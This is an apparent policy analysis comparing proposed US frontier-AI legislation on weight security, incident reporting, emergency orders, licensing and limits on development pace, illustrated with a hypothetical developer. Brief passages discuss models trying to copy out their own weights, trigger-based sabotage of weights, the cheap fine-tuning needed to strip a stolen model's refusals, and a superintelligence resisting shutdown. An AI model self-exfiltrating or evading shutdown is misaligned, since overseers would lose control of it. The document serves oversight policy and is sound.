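Reporting an incident to the government helps most while someone can still stop it. But once thieves have copied a model's weights, the developer can't stop them from using the copy or making more. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them online, and Meta couldn't take them back.

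Stolen weights also come without most of a developer's safeguards. Sedge, the retail group's AI division, runs filters that block dangerous answers and software that looks for suspicious customers, but these are separate programs on Sedge's servers, and the thief takes only the model. Sedge has also trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. The thief can undo this with a little more training. Suppose it takes 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 500 billion active parameters would need:

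6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 operations

That is one four-millionth of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the model. A hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could do it in five minutes at full speed.

### Who might steal a model

Criminals could use a stolen model for fraud and hacking, or threaten to publish it unless the developer paid them. A foreign government could give the model to its hackers and weapons scientists, and save its AI companies billions of dollars in training costs.

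An employee could sell the weights or take them to a competitor. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files concerned chips and data centres rather than weights, but the case shows why insider theft is hard to prevent, since most defences don't stop an engineer who needs access to the material for work.

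Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would also require developers to report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to copy its own weights out without permission.

Large weight files are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. Suppose Sedge's weights take up two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If Sedge limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to two megabytes a second, the same copy would take nearly 12 days. The limit needn't affect customers much, because a model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights. It would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

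### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attack it should usually defeat.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
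| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

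To reach a higher security level, a company has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and monitor those people more closely. It may also need hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the chips are using them. The level describes the whole system, so one weak point can lower it. If Sedge encrypted its storage perfectly but let 2,000 employees download the weights, it would not be at SL3.

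Anthropic gave one of the more specific public accounts of its weight security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. It described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing traffic. These were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers outside governments, but not the most sophisticated states or insiders, a level of protection close to SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used the same scale for its goals, recommending SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research.

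These accounts describe the companies' goals, and outsiders can't easily check whether the companies met them, as ARI and its allies complained in their September letter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* devotes about two of its roughly 20 pages to security risk management. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders, but did not set a security level for developers to reach.

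### What the proposals require

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules for frontier AI and finds that nearly all require security measures, such as protecting weights from unauthorised access. The federal proposals also treat weight security as important, but they call for quite different measures.

The July FRONTIER text mainly requires companies to describe their security. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer protects "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", and the developer must follow it. A promise that two people will approve every copy of the weights would be easy to check, but a promise of "industry-standard security" would commit the company to very little. Larch, the startup with little revenue, would not have to write a framework, although its model is worth as much to a thief as Sedge's.

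The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could perhaps turn this into a real standard. The minimum requirements for frameworks have to address weight security, so the Under Secretary might use them to require that companies reach SL3. A company would probably object that the bill requires only information about its cybersecurity. It could also quote the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow". The sponsors could settle this by stating in the bill that the minimum requirements may include security levels.

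OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to implement protections for unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, not merely describe them. But it does not specify a level of protection either, so a court or regulator would have to decide how much is enough. The blueprint would also have outside assessors periodically review the security of frontier models.

SAFE would require models to meet safety requirements written by the government, so it could set a standard for protecting weights if those requirements include security. Evaluators inside the company could then check its security as well as the model, before the company's own engineers start using the model. MONITOR's regulator could refuse to approve a model whose weights were badly protected, but a check tied to release might come late. Sedge's engineers used their model for more than five months before customers got it, and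 the weights could have been stolen during that time. The revised FRONTIER text has no binding federal safety standards, so it is less likely to set one for security.

The June executive order does not oblige companies to protect their weights, because its reviews are voluntary, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has more force, but only over developers that sell to the Pentagon. It directs the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering weights, insiders and supply chains, with the aim of requiring contractors to follow them.

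Moran's bill relies on reports, including those of attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success, and imposes no duty to protect weights. A clumsy phishing email would not count, but an intruder who needed only one more password to reach the weights when Sedge stopped them would. The July text covers only actual access, modification or copying, so the government might never hear about that intruder.

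An intruder may prefer to alter the weights rather than steal them. Slight changes could make Sedge's model write insecure code whenever a customer mentions a particular company, and Sedge would then distribute the sabotaged model itself. The July text makes such tampering reportable too.

Moran's wording on models that copy themselves is less clear. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to remove its weights without permission or "facilitate unauthorized transfer" of them "outside of a testing environment". That last phrase could describe either where the weights are going or where the behaviour happens, and an attempt during a test would count only under the first reading. Commerce should clarify the phrase in its guidelines, since developers are most likely to see this behaviour in tests.

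### The proposed federal study

The June draft of the Great American AI Act took the most cautious approach. It would have required the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study, within a year, the physical, digital and other protections for the weights of highly capable models and judge whether they were good enough to prevent theft. As Cybersecurity Dive noted, the GAO would also have examined the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. AI companies use a lot of this software, so a flaw in one popular package could give a thief a way into several labs.

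The section's heading in the June draft mentions data centres, but the list of what the study must cover does not. The GAO could still have examined them under "physical" protections, since the weights are stored there. A bigger problem is that the section gave the GAO no new power to enter private companies or demand their records, so it would have had to rely on what the companies chose to show it.

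The July text dropped the study, which is a pity because Congress is choosing between disclosure and mandatory standards without a public account of how secure the labs are now. The study would have been cheap, and the GAO could have published its conclusions while keeping the details secret. But if attackers are already trying to steal model weights, a year-long study is a poor substitute for a security rule.

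### A theft in May

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government steal a Sedge engineer's password and use her account to copy an unreleased model in small pieces over ten days. On Friday 14 May 2027 at 10:00, a colleague notices that the account has been opening weight files. He phones the engineer, who is on holiday and has not logged in for two weeks. On Tuesday 18 May, investigators confirm that a complete copy has left the company, though nobody has been hurt.

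| Rule | Sedge's duty before the theft | Report due | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER text | Describe its weight security and follow the description | Monday 17 May, 10:00 | Yearly audit of whether it followed the description |
| June draft | The same | Saturday 29 May | Licensed verifier checks compliance and adequacy |
| Moran's bill | None | Friday 21 May, or sooner if Commerce requires it | Follow-up reports, and Commerce informs Congress |
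| OpenAI's blueprint | Protect the weights against hackers and insiders | Possibly none | Yearly audit and periodic outside assessments |
| California's SB 53 | Describe its weight security and follow the description | None | — |

Under the July text, unauthorised access is enough to start the 72 hours, and by Friday morning Sedge has good reason to believe that an outsider has accessed the files. Its report is therefore due the day before it knows that a copy has been taken. An early report is useful here because intelligence agencies may recognise the hackers' methods, and other labs may have the same intruders on their networks.

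However, the text does not ensure that either group finds out. The report goes to the Under Secretary, and Sedge would not have to call the FBI because nobody is in immediate danger. Moran's bill handles this better because it expressly lets Commerce share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", and gives unauthorised access to sensitive weights as an example. Read literally, the blueprint would require companies to protect an unreleased model but not to report its theft. This gap is probably unintended, but Congress should not copy the wording, because an unreleased model may be the most valuable one a company has.

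California would not require a developer to report the theft of model weights until the stolen model had hurt someone, and by then a report would be of little use in responding to the theft.

None of the rules in the table would get the weights back. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could order Sedge to stop using the model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind Sedge, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would not bind the hackers, who could then be the only people still using the model.

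SAFE might let victims sue the developer. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But if the hackers told the stolen model to empty a bank's accounts, the hackers would have intended the result even though Sedge did not, so it isn't obvious that Sedge would have to pay. The case for making it pay would be much stronger if it had protected the weights poorly.

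### Two bills that would create more copies

S. 2938 would give the Energy Department copies of model weights, and Senator Warner's S. 5061 would give copies to the NSA. Under S. 5061, a company would be fined at least $100,000 for each day it kept its model available without complying, according to PolicyRisk. Warner introduced the bill without cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

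Both agencies know far more about resisting foreign spies than a retail group does, but an agency that held the weights of every leading lab would be a more attractive target than any single lab. The NSA has lost secrets before. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools, and criminals later used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Testers can do most of their work on the developer's servers, so a bill could allow the transfer of weights only for the few classified tests that need it.

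### Weights that a developer releases on purpose

Some developers publish their models' weights, known as open weights, so that anyone can download, study and change the models. Researchers can examine these models more closely than those available only through a website, and businesses that use them do not depend on one supplier. Open weights pose the same safety problem as stolen weights, although the developer chose to release them.

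The July text allows this. Its security duty covers only nonpublic weights, so the duty ends when the developer publishes them. The text lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new transparency report. If Larch offered its model through a website in March and published the weights in August, it would need a report each time but no one's permission. Because Larch has no safety framework, the August report might contain no risk assessment, even though an assessment matters most when weights are released.

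The incident rule works poorly for open weights because it makes any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights reportable, without limiting this to nonpublic weights. If Larch's licence forbade users to remove the safeguards, a hobbyist who removed them would be modifying the weights without authorisation. Larch would have to report each such modification within 72 hours of finding out about it. The sponsors could avoid this by adding the word "nonpublic", which they already use in the rule on frameworks.

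A stricter law could make developers prove that a model is safe before publishing its weights, but it would probably be challenged in court. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights themselves, but that restricting their open release would still be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on expression before it happens. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. A rule that requires companies to guard secret weights avoids most of this legal problem, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing what they want to. The stricter law would also face a political obstacle, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models.

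Open weights also limit what security can achieve. If open models are six months behind Sedge's best model, keeping Sedge's weights safe delays an attacker by about six months. That delay can still be very valuable, because it would give hospitals and power companies time to fix the software flaws that the new model can find.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is distillation from someone else's model. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's models this way.

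Suppose a rival opens 500 accounts with Sedge and collects five billion tokens of answers. At $15 per million tokens, this costs $75,000, a tiny fraction of what Sedge spent on its model. The rival still has to train its own model, which will probably be worse than Sedge's. The 500 accounts never had access to the weights, so Sedge has nothing to report under the July text. Moran's bill defines weights more broadly, to include other "internal artifacts" sufficient to reproduce a model, but it does not cover this case either, because answers sent to a customer are not internal.

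The July text mentions distillation in its section on emergency orders. An order against Sedge's model would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on its output. This stops Sedge from evading the order by training a near-copy, but it would not stop the rival, because the rival is not acting with Sedge.

The June draft came closer to addressing the problem by directing CAISI to develop voluntary standards against several threats to AI systems, including "model extraction", a general term for copying a model by querying it. Such standards might recommend checking customers' identities, limiting each account's usage and looking for accounts that send suspiciously similar queries. These measures are very different from securing a file, so a law on weight security would need a separate provision for them. They also can't be too strict, because an honest business may have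 good reasons to send a model a million queries.

### Should the law require a security level?

The main argument for requiring a set level of security is that a theft harms people other than the developer. Sedge would lose its lead over competitors, but people attacked with the stolen model would lose much more. If Sedge considers only its own losses, it will spend too little on security. Requiring developers to publish a description of their security helps only if customers or investors punish weak security, and they can't do that if every company describes its security as "industry-standard".

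Cost is a fairly weak objection, at least up to SL3. If Sedge hired 100 security specialists at $400,000 each, it would pay $40 million a year, or 2% of the roughly $2 billion it spends on AI. The higher levels could require new data centres and hardware, which would cost far more.

Companies may object more to slower research than to the expense. If 300 researchers each spent half an hour a day waiting for permission to use the weights, Sedge would lose 150 hours of work daily, equivalent to about 19 full-time researchers. A company that accepted this delay alone would fall behind its competitors. One argument for a legal standard is that it would slow all American developers. Foreign developers would not have to comply, but they would gain much more from stealing an American model than from a small delay to American research.

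Publishing the details of a defence could help attackers, and the July text lets companies redact them, but this removes the useful parts of the description. Companies could instead publish a RAND level. From a statement such as "SL3, confirmed by an outside tester in March", customers would learn something about the company's security without giving hackers much help. The tester could keep the detailed findings at the company, where government inspectors could read them, whereas under the July text the Under Secretary would receive the unredacted frameworks and so hold the security plans of every large lab.

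The best objection to a high mandatory level is that private companies can't reach it alone. RAND concluded that protecting weights against the most capable attackers, as SL5 requires, would take much more investment over several years. A company can improve its own security, but it can't intercept a foreign agency's messages to learn which employee the agency has recruited. If Congress required SL5 immediately, it would in effect ban frontier models.

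The proposals already include some of the help companies need. The June draft would have extended until 2035 a law that lets companies and the government share information about cyber threats without fear of lawsuits or antitrust cases. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty on sharing threat intelligence. The government could also run background checks on the employees with the closest access to the weights, warn companies about particular attackers, and provide teams to test security by trying to break in.

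A law could therefore require SL3 soon for any company with a frontier model, including Larch, and SL4 later for models the government finds especially dangerous. SL5 would have to wait until the government could provide the necessary help. The break-in teams would matter at every stage, because controls that look convincing on paper can fail when someone competent tries to steal the weights.

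## Powers to correct, delay or stop a model

The government can stop a model only while its developer still controls the weights. The proposals differ over how early officials could intervene and whom they would have to convince first. The mildest proposal relies on a private verifier's advice, and the most drastic would ban a whole class of AI before anyone builds it.

### Recommending a fix or ordering one

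Under the July FRONTIER text, a licensed verifier recommends corrections, and a very large developer must respond but faces no penalty for declining to make them. The verifier may refer violations of the bill's verification section to the U.S. attorney general and to state attorneys general who have opted in, who can ask a judge for an injunction. If Sedge, now a very large developer, refused to show its verifier the logs of a test, the judge could order it to hand them over. But having a dangerous model does not violate that section, so a judge could make Sedge respond to the verifier's report without requiring it to fix anything.

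Unless the Under Secretary wrote rules requiring some corrections, the only clear way to compel a fix would be an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can make a restriction depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so an order could let Sedge keep selling its model as long as a particular filter was running. The order must also describe any correction that would remove the danger.

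But the Secretary can issue such an order only for an imminent catastrophic risk. If the verifier found a serious weakness that might matter next year, no official would have clear authority to order Sedge to repair it now. SAFE's binding safety standards would fill this gap, because they would apply whether or not the danger was imminent.

### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER text

The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part. The process has four stages:

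1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for one. The Secretary must show it the evidence and decide within 30 days of the request.
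3. **Final order.** The Secretary sets out the facts and reasons in a written finding. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding.
4. **Court.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

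The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days.

The Secretary could lose this power by acting too slowly. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. If Sedge asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, five days would be left to issue the final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, Sedge could restart the model, even if it was as dangerous as before.

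At the hearing, the Secretary has to meet a fairly modest standard, showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. A final order also needs a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who wants fewer constraints has a reason not to publish any.

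The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is also broad. It means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, a risk is "present" if it exists today, even if the deaths would come in five years. In the earlier example, a verifier could approve Sedge's model despite a 1% chance that it would help someone kill 20,000 people, because its expected benefits were larger. On the literal reading, the Secretary could suspend that model the next day. A court would probably hold that "imminent" adds some further requirement, but the sponsors should specify what it is.

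The power covers every frontier developer, including Larch, but only a licensed verifier has a duty to alert the Secretary, and Larch does not have a verifier. Larch's incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, who has no express duty to pass them on. The Secretary does not have to act on a warning either.

### Could the president use another power instead?

The July text makes these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the Washington court to strike down any other restriction imposed on that ground.

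The clause responds to a real worry. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Congress designed export licences to keep goods and technology from foreign buyers, not to judge whether a model is safe.

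The July clause might not have prevented that letter. It applies only when officials rely wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could avoid it by citing foreign policy or a danger that is not imminent. The clause would therefore restrain officials more when they have the strongest reason to stop a model than when they have a weaker one.

The FRONTIER Act could also conflict with other bills. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That test is looser than the FRONTIER Act's because it doesn't require the harm to be imminent. If Congress passed both bills, Homeland Security might be unable to use this power in an emergency unless the July bill expressly referred to the FRONTIER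 Act's section on emergency orders.

Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE and the revised FRONTIER text would also let the government block dangerous models. SAFE's sponsors describe its emergency power as "targeted" and reserve it for "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost immediately, well before most of the bill took effect. The 45-day and 90-day limits are from the July FRONTIER text, and the two later texts may not keep them.

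### Asking a court first

Anthropic's October draft would move the decision to stop a model from the Commerce Department to a federal court. Commerce would have to petition the court and show an imminent catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the threshold in the July text.

The July text and Anthropic's draft differ in how a judge would treat the evidence. Under the July text, a judge reviewing a final order asks whether the Secretary acted reasonably and lawfully. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to make a detailed case of its own, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. If Commerce's experts and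 Sedge's experts disagreed about whether a model could help a novice grow a virus, a judge with no training in biology would have to choose between them.

The court would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm that could result from issuing no order. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce's whole case would be about a catastrophe, but a lawyer for Sedge would point out that Congress had listed only the harm from issuing an order.

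Calvin also argues that the draft would probably make a court order harder to get, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never make up for this by setting a general standard for what counts as safe, and would have to argue each case from the beginning.

Hashim, a critic of the October draft, credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle failed containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the language on state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Anthropic's June framework went much further and would have let the government block or reverse a release, so the October draft may not be the company's final position.

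### The Senate's duty of care

The Senate negotiators, John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat), wanted to let the government block models and to impose a duty of care on developers. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan reported in September, citing Reuters. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how strong the blocking power would be or who would run the safety tests.

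A duty of care is a familiar idea from accident law. A person owes it to others to take reasonable precautions, and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have been expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability × size of harm

If the inequality holds, leaving out the precaution was careless. It holds easily for the $10 million filter in the earlier example, which would have prevented $1.3 billion of expected harm. Sedge could leave that filter out under the July text, but would probably have to install it under a duty of care.

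A duty like this does not go out of date, because what is reasonable changes as better safeguards appear. But it is vague, so Sedge could not be sure it had done enough until a court ruled, and a ruling after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims. The duty therefore works mainly by making companies careful in advance, while the blocking power deals with cases where they were not careful enough. How well the duty would work depends on who could sue and for how much.

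### Approval before release

MONITOR, which would require the government's approval before each release, reverses the starting position.

An emergency order requires the government to notice a danger, gather evidence and act in time, and the developer is free to proceed if the government fails to do so. Under a licensing system, the developer must satisfy the regulator before release, so a delay keeps the model off the market. The United States regulates new medicines this way. Licensing makes sense when a mistake would be very harmful and hard to reverse, as releasing a dangerous model's weights would be. It makes less sense for a model only slightly different from one already on sale, so a good licensing law would need a quick route for small updates.

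OpenAI's blueprint falls between the two. It would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement is therefore only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. In practice, CAISI could delay a release temporarily and make sure the company knew about any serious problems it found. Beyond that, the blueprint relies on liability, since a company that ignored a warning could face lawsuits for severe harm.

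### Limits on the pace of development

All of the powers above apply to a particular model. SAFE would also let CAISI control how fast a company develops new models, which Hashim and colleagues say no earlier bill had addressed directly. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of "meaningful human oversight".

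The simplest input to limit is computing power. Suppose Sedge trained its last model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and may at most triple that within a year, to 3.6 × 10^26. If better training methods halve the computing needed for a given ability over the same year, a new model trained at the limit will be as capable as one that would have needed 7.2 × 10^26 operations before. Sedge's effective computing power will have grown sixfold, even though it kept to the limit. CAISI could set a tighter limit to allow for this, but it would have to estimate the improvement in advance.

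A limit on capabilities avoids that problem but needs an agreed measure. In late November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely next words. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company facing a legal limit would have a strong reason to game it.

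The power over human oversight may matter most, because AI agents already do a lot of AI research. An agent can propose an experiment, write the code, run it, read the results and choose the next experiment. If nobody has to approve these steps, the work can go as fast as the computers allow, and better agents can build even better ones. Hashim and colleagues conclude that SAFE would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

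How much such a rule would slow research depends on what a person has to approve. Suppose Sedge's agents run 1,000 experiments a day and CAISI requires a person to understand and approve each one. If that takes 20 minutes, one researcher can approve 24 in an eight-hour day, so Sedge would need 42 full-time reviewers, or 84 if the number of experiments doubled. If CAISI required approval only for the few large training runs Sedge starts each year, the agents would hardly slow down. A strict rule could also fail if tired reviewers approved each experiment after ten seconds, so CAISI would need to check what the reviewers understood.

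CAISI would need to know a lot about a company's research before it could set sensible limits. A framework from ARI would help by making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

If the pacing powers were among the SAFE measures that start 18 months after enactment, CAISI could not use them until well into 2028, even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027. According to Hashim, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027. If it does, the limits would take effect after the acceleration they were meant to prevent. Congress could easily start the human-oversight power earlier, alongside the emergency orders.

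### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has a bill to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. With a ban, Congress makes the main decision, so officials need evidence only that a particular model meets the definition, not that it is dangerous. Unless the law has an expiry date, the ban lasts until Congress repeals it. A company could still argue in court that its model was not superintelligent or that the ban was unconstitutional.

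Superintelligence would be difficult to define in law. The term itself is ambiguous, because Trump's September order made "Super Intelligence" the administration's term for AI in general. If the law defined superintelligence by what a system can do, a developer might not know that it had broken the law until training was over. A limit on computing power would be clear in advance, but it would forbid some harmless models and allow dangerous ones that needed less computing.

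Supporters of a ban argue that the other powers would come too late. An emergency order depends on the developer being able to switch the system off, and a superintelligent system might be able to prevent that or persuade people not to try. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that the technology would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached that agreement.

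The main objection to a ban is that it would give up enormous benefits, including in medicine, because of a danger that may prove manageable. A ban would also be hard to apply abroad. Limits on pace address the same fear more flexibly, since CAISI could relax them as safety research improved, but that flexibility also exposes them to lobbying.

### A hazard two weeks before release

Suppose that each of the four proposals below is fully in force and that Sedge plans to release a new model on 15 June 2027. On 1 June, its verifier finds that the filter for questions about dangerous pathogens fails in several languages, and that the model then gives a novice accurate help with growing a virus. Sedge needs three weeks to retrain the filter.

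Under the July FRONTIER text, if the verifier considers the risk imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary by 4 June. The Secretary could give Sedge the weekend to respond and issue a provisional order on Monday 7 June, forbidding release until the filter works. Sedge finishes the filter on 22 June and asks the Secretary to lift the order. The Secretary must answer by 6 July, so the release is up to three weeks late.

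If the verifier decides only that its last favourable finding no longer holds, it has until 8 June to send a supplemental report to Sedge and the Under Secretary. Sedge must answer by 15 June, the day of the release, and the verifier must give its opinion of that answer by 22 June. Sedge could therefore release the model with the broken filter before the verifier's opinion is due, unless its own framework forbade this. The Under Secretary could warn the Secretary on 8 June, and the Secretary could still issue an order, but neither is required to act.

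Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have two weeks to collect its own evidence, file a petition and convince a judge. This is possible because federal judges can issue temporary orders within days in urgent cases. But Sedge would argue that a delay hurts its users, and it could release the model on 15 June if the judge had not ruled.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model before Sedge's staff used it, and might have found the fault months earlier. If they missed it, the Secretary could block the release because the model was unacceptably dangerous. Under MONITOR, the regulator would withhold its approval until it was satisfied with the new filter. If it had approved the model before 1 June, it would have to use the bill's power to block dangerous models instead.

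| | July FRONTIER text | Anthropic's draft | SAFE draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in Commerce |
| What would stop the release | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk, shown in court | Failing federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Lack of approval |
| If officials do nothing by 15 June | Sedge can release | Sedge can release | Sedge can release only if the model meets the standards | Sedge can't release without approval |
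| How Sedge could object | Hearing in Commerce, then federal court | In court, before any order | Sponsors promise due process | — |

### Speed and due process

A developer can publish a model's weights within hours, and an order to stop the release is useless once they are out. This is the best argument for letting an official act before a judge has heard the case. The argument is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off at any time, although a few days' delay can still be enough for a serious attack.

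A 45-day provisional order on a model that earned $10 million a day would cost its developer $450 million, and the July text offers no compensation if the Secretary was wrong. During those 45 days the company could challenge the order in court only by claiming that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The Secretary can choose the officer who hears the company's objections. The Secretary must send the provisional order to congressional committees within three days but need not publish it, because the duty to publish covers only final orders and decisions to lift an order.

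American law has long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food that its inspectors considered rotten without first hearing the owner, partly because the owner could sue for damages afterwards. The July text also lets officials act first, but it does not provide for a suit for damages afterwards. Congress could allow immediate orders but let a judge review them within about ten days. That would be much fairer to the developer and would hardly weaken the government's power to act against a real danger.

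### Political misuse

The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and could use an emergency order to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim thinks fear of this shaped Anthropic's draft, because he believes "a capricious executive branch" has targeted the company. The strongest protection in the proposals is requiring the Secretary to convince an independent judge first.

The July text relies on several weaker protections. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order, show the developer the evidence at a hearing and report to Congress, so misuse would leave a record that a court could examine. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. Requiring both to agree might help, though less than it seems, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary.

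Licensing is easier to misuse quietly, because the regulator can hurt a company by doing nothing, which leaves the company no order to challenge. Federal courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but such cases can take longer than a frontier model's commercial life. A firm deadline in MONITOR would reduce this danger. But if models were approved automatically when the deadline passed, an understaffed regulator would approve models it had never examined.

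### Mistakes in both directions

Regulators can stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through, and the two errors are not equally costly. Sedge's model had expected benefits of $4 billion a year, so a 45-day halt would lose about $500 million of them. The attack that its verifier worried about would do $260 billion of harm. On these figures, the halt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the attack:

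$500 million ÷ $260 billion ≈ 0.002

This favours letting officials act on limited evidence for a short time, but not letting them renew an order for years on the same evidence. The costs keep growing while the order lasts, and the company and the regulator have time to find out whether the danger is real. The July text gets this roughly right by requiring a new finding every 90 days.

Officials may still be too cautious. If they approve a model that kills people, the public will blame them, but few people will notice if a medicine arrives a year late because they blocked a safe model. Narrow orders reduce the harm from mistakes. An order could, for example, keep a model's answers on virology from the public while hospitals kept using it for everything else.

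### Foreign competition

Competition with China is a fairly weak argument against emergency orders. Opponents of these powers argue that every delay helps China catch up, because an American order does not slow down Chinese laboratories. A 90-day order against one of Sedge's models would seriously hurt Sedge, but the other American labs would carry on working, so the country would lose little of its lead. Having a close foreign competitor also does not reduce the danger a model poses.

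The argument has more force against limits on pace, which could bind every American developer at once. Suppose the American labs train their best models with twice as much computing power as their foreign rivals. If CAISI let American computing triple each year while foreign computing quadrupled, the American lead would last a little under two and a half years:

2 × (3/4)^t = 1, so t ≈ 2.4

Computing power isn't the only thing that matters, and two years of slower progress could be very valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control the systems. But the limits would be hard to maintain as the gap closed, unless foreign governments accepted similar ones. CAISI could also start with the power over human oversight, which would slow automated research directly without limiting how many chips companies could buy.

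## Enforcement, starting dates and state law

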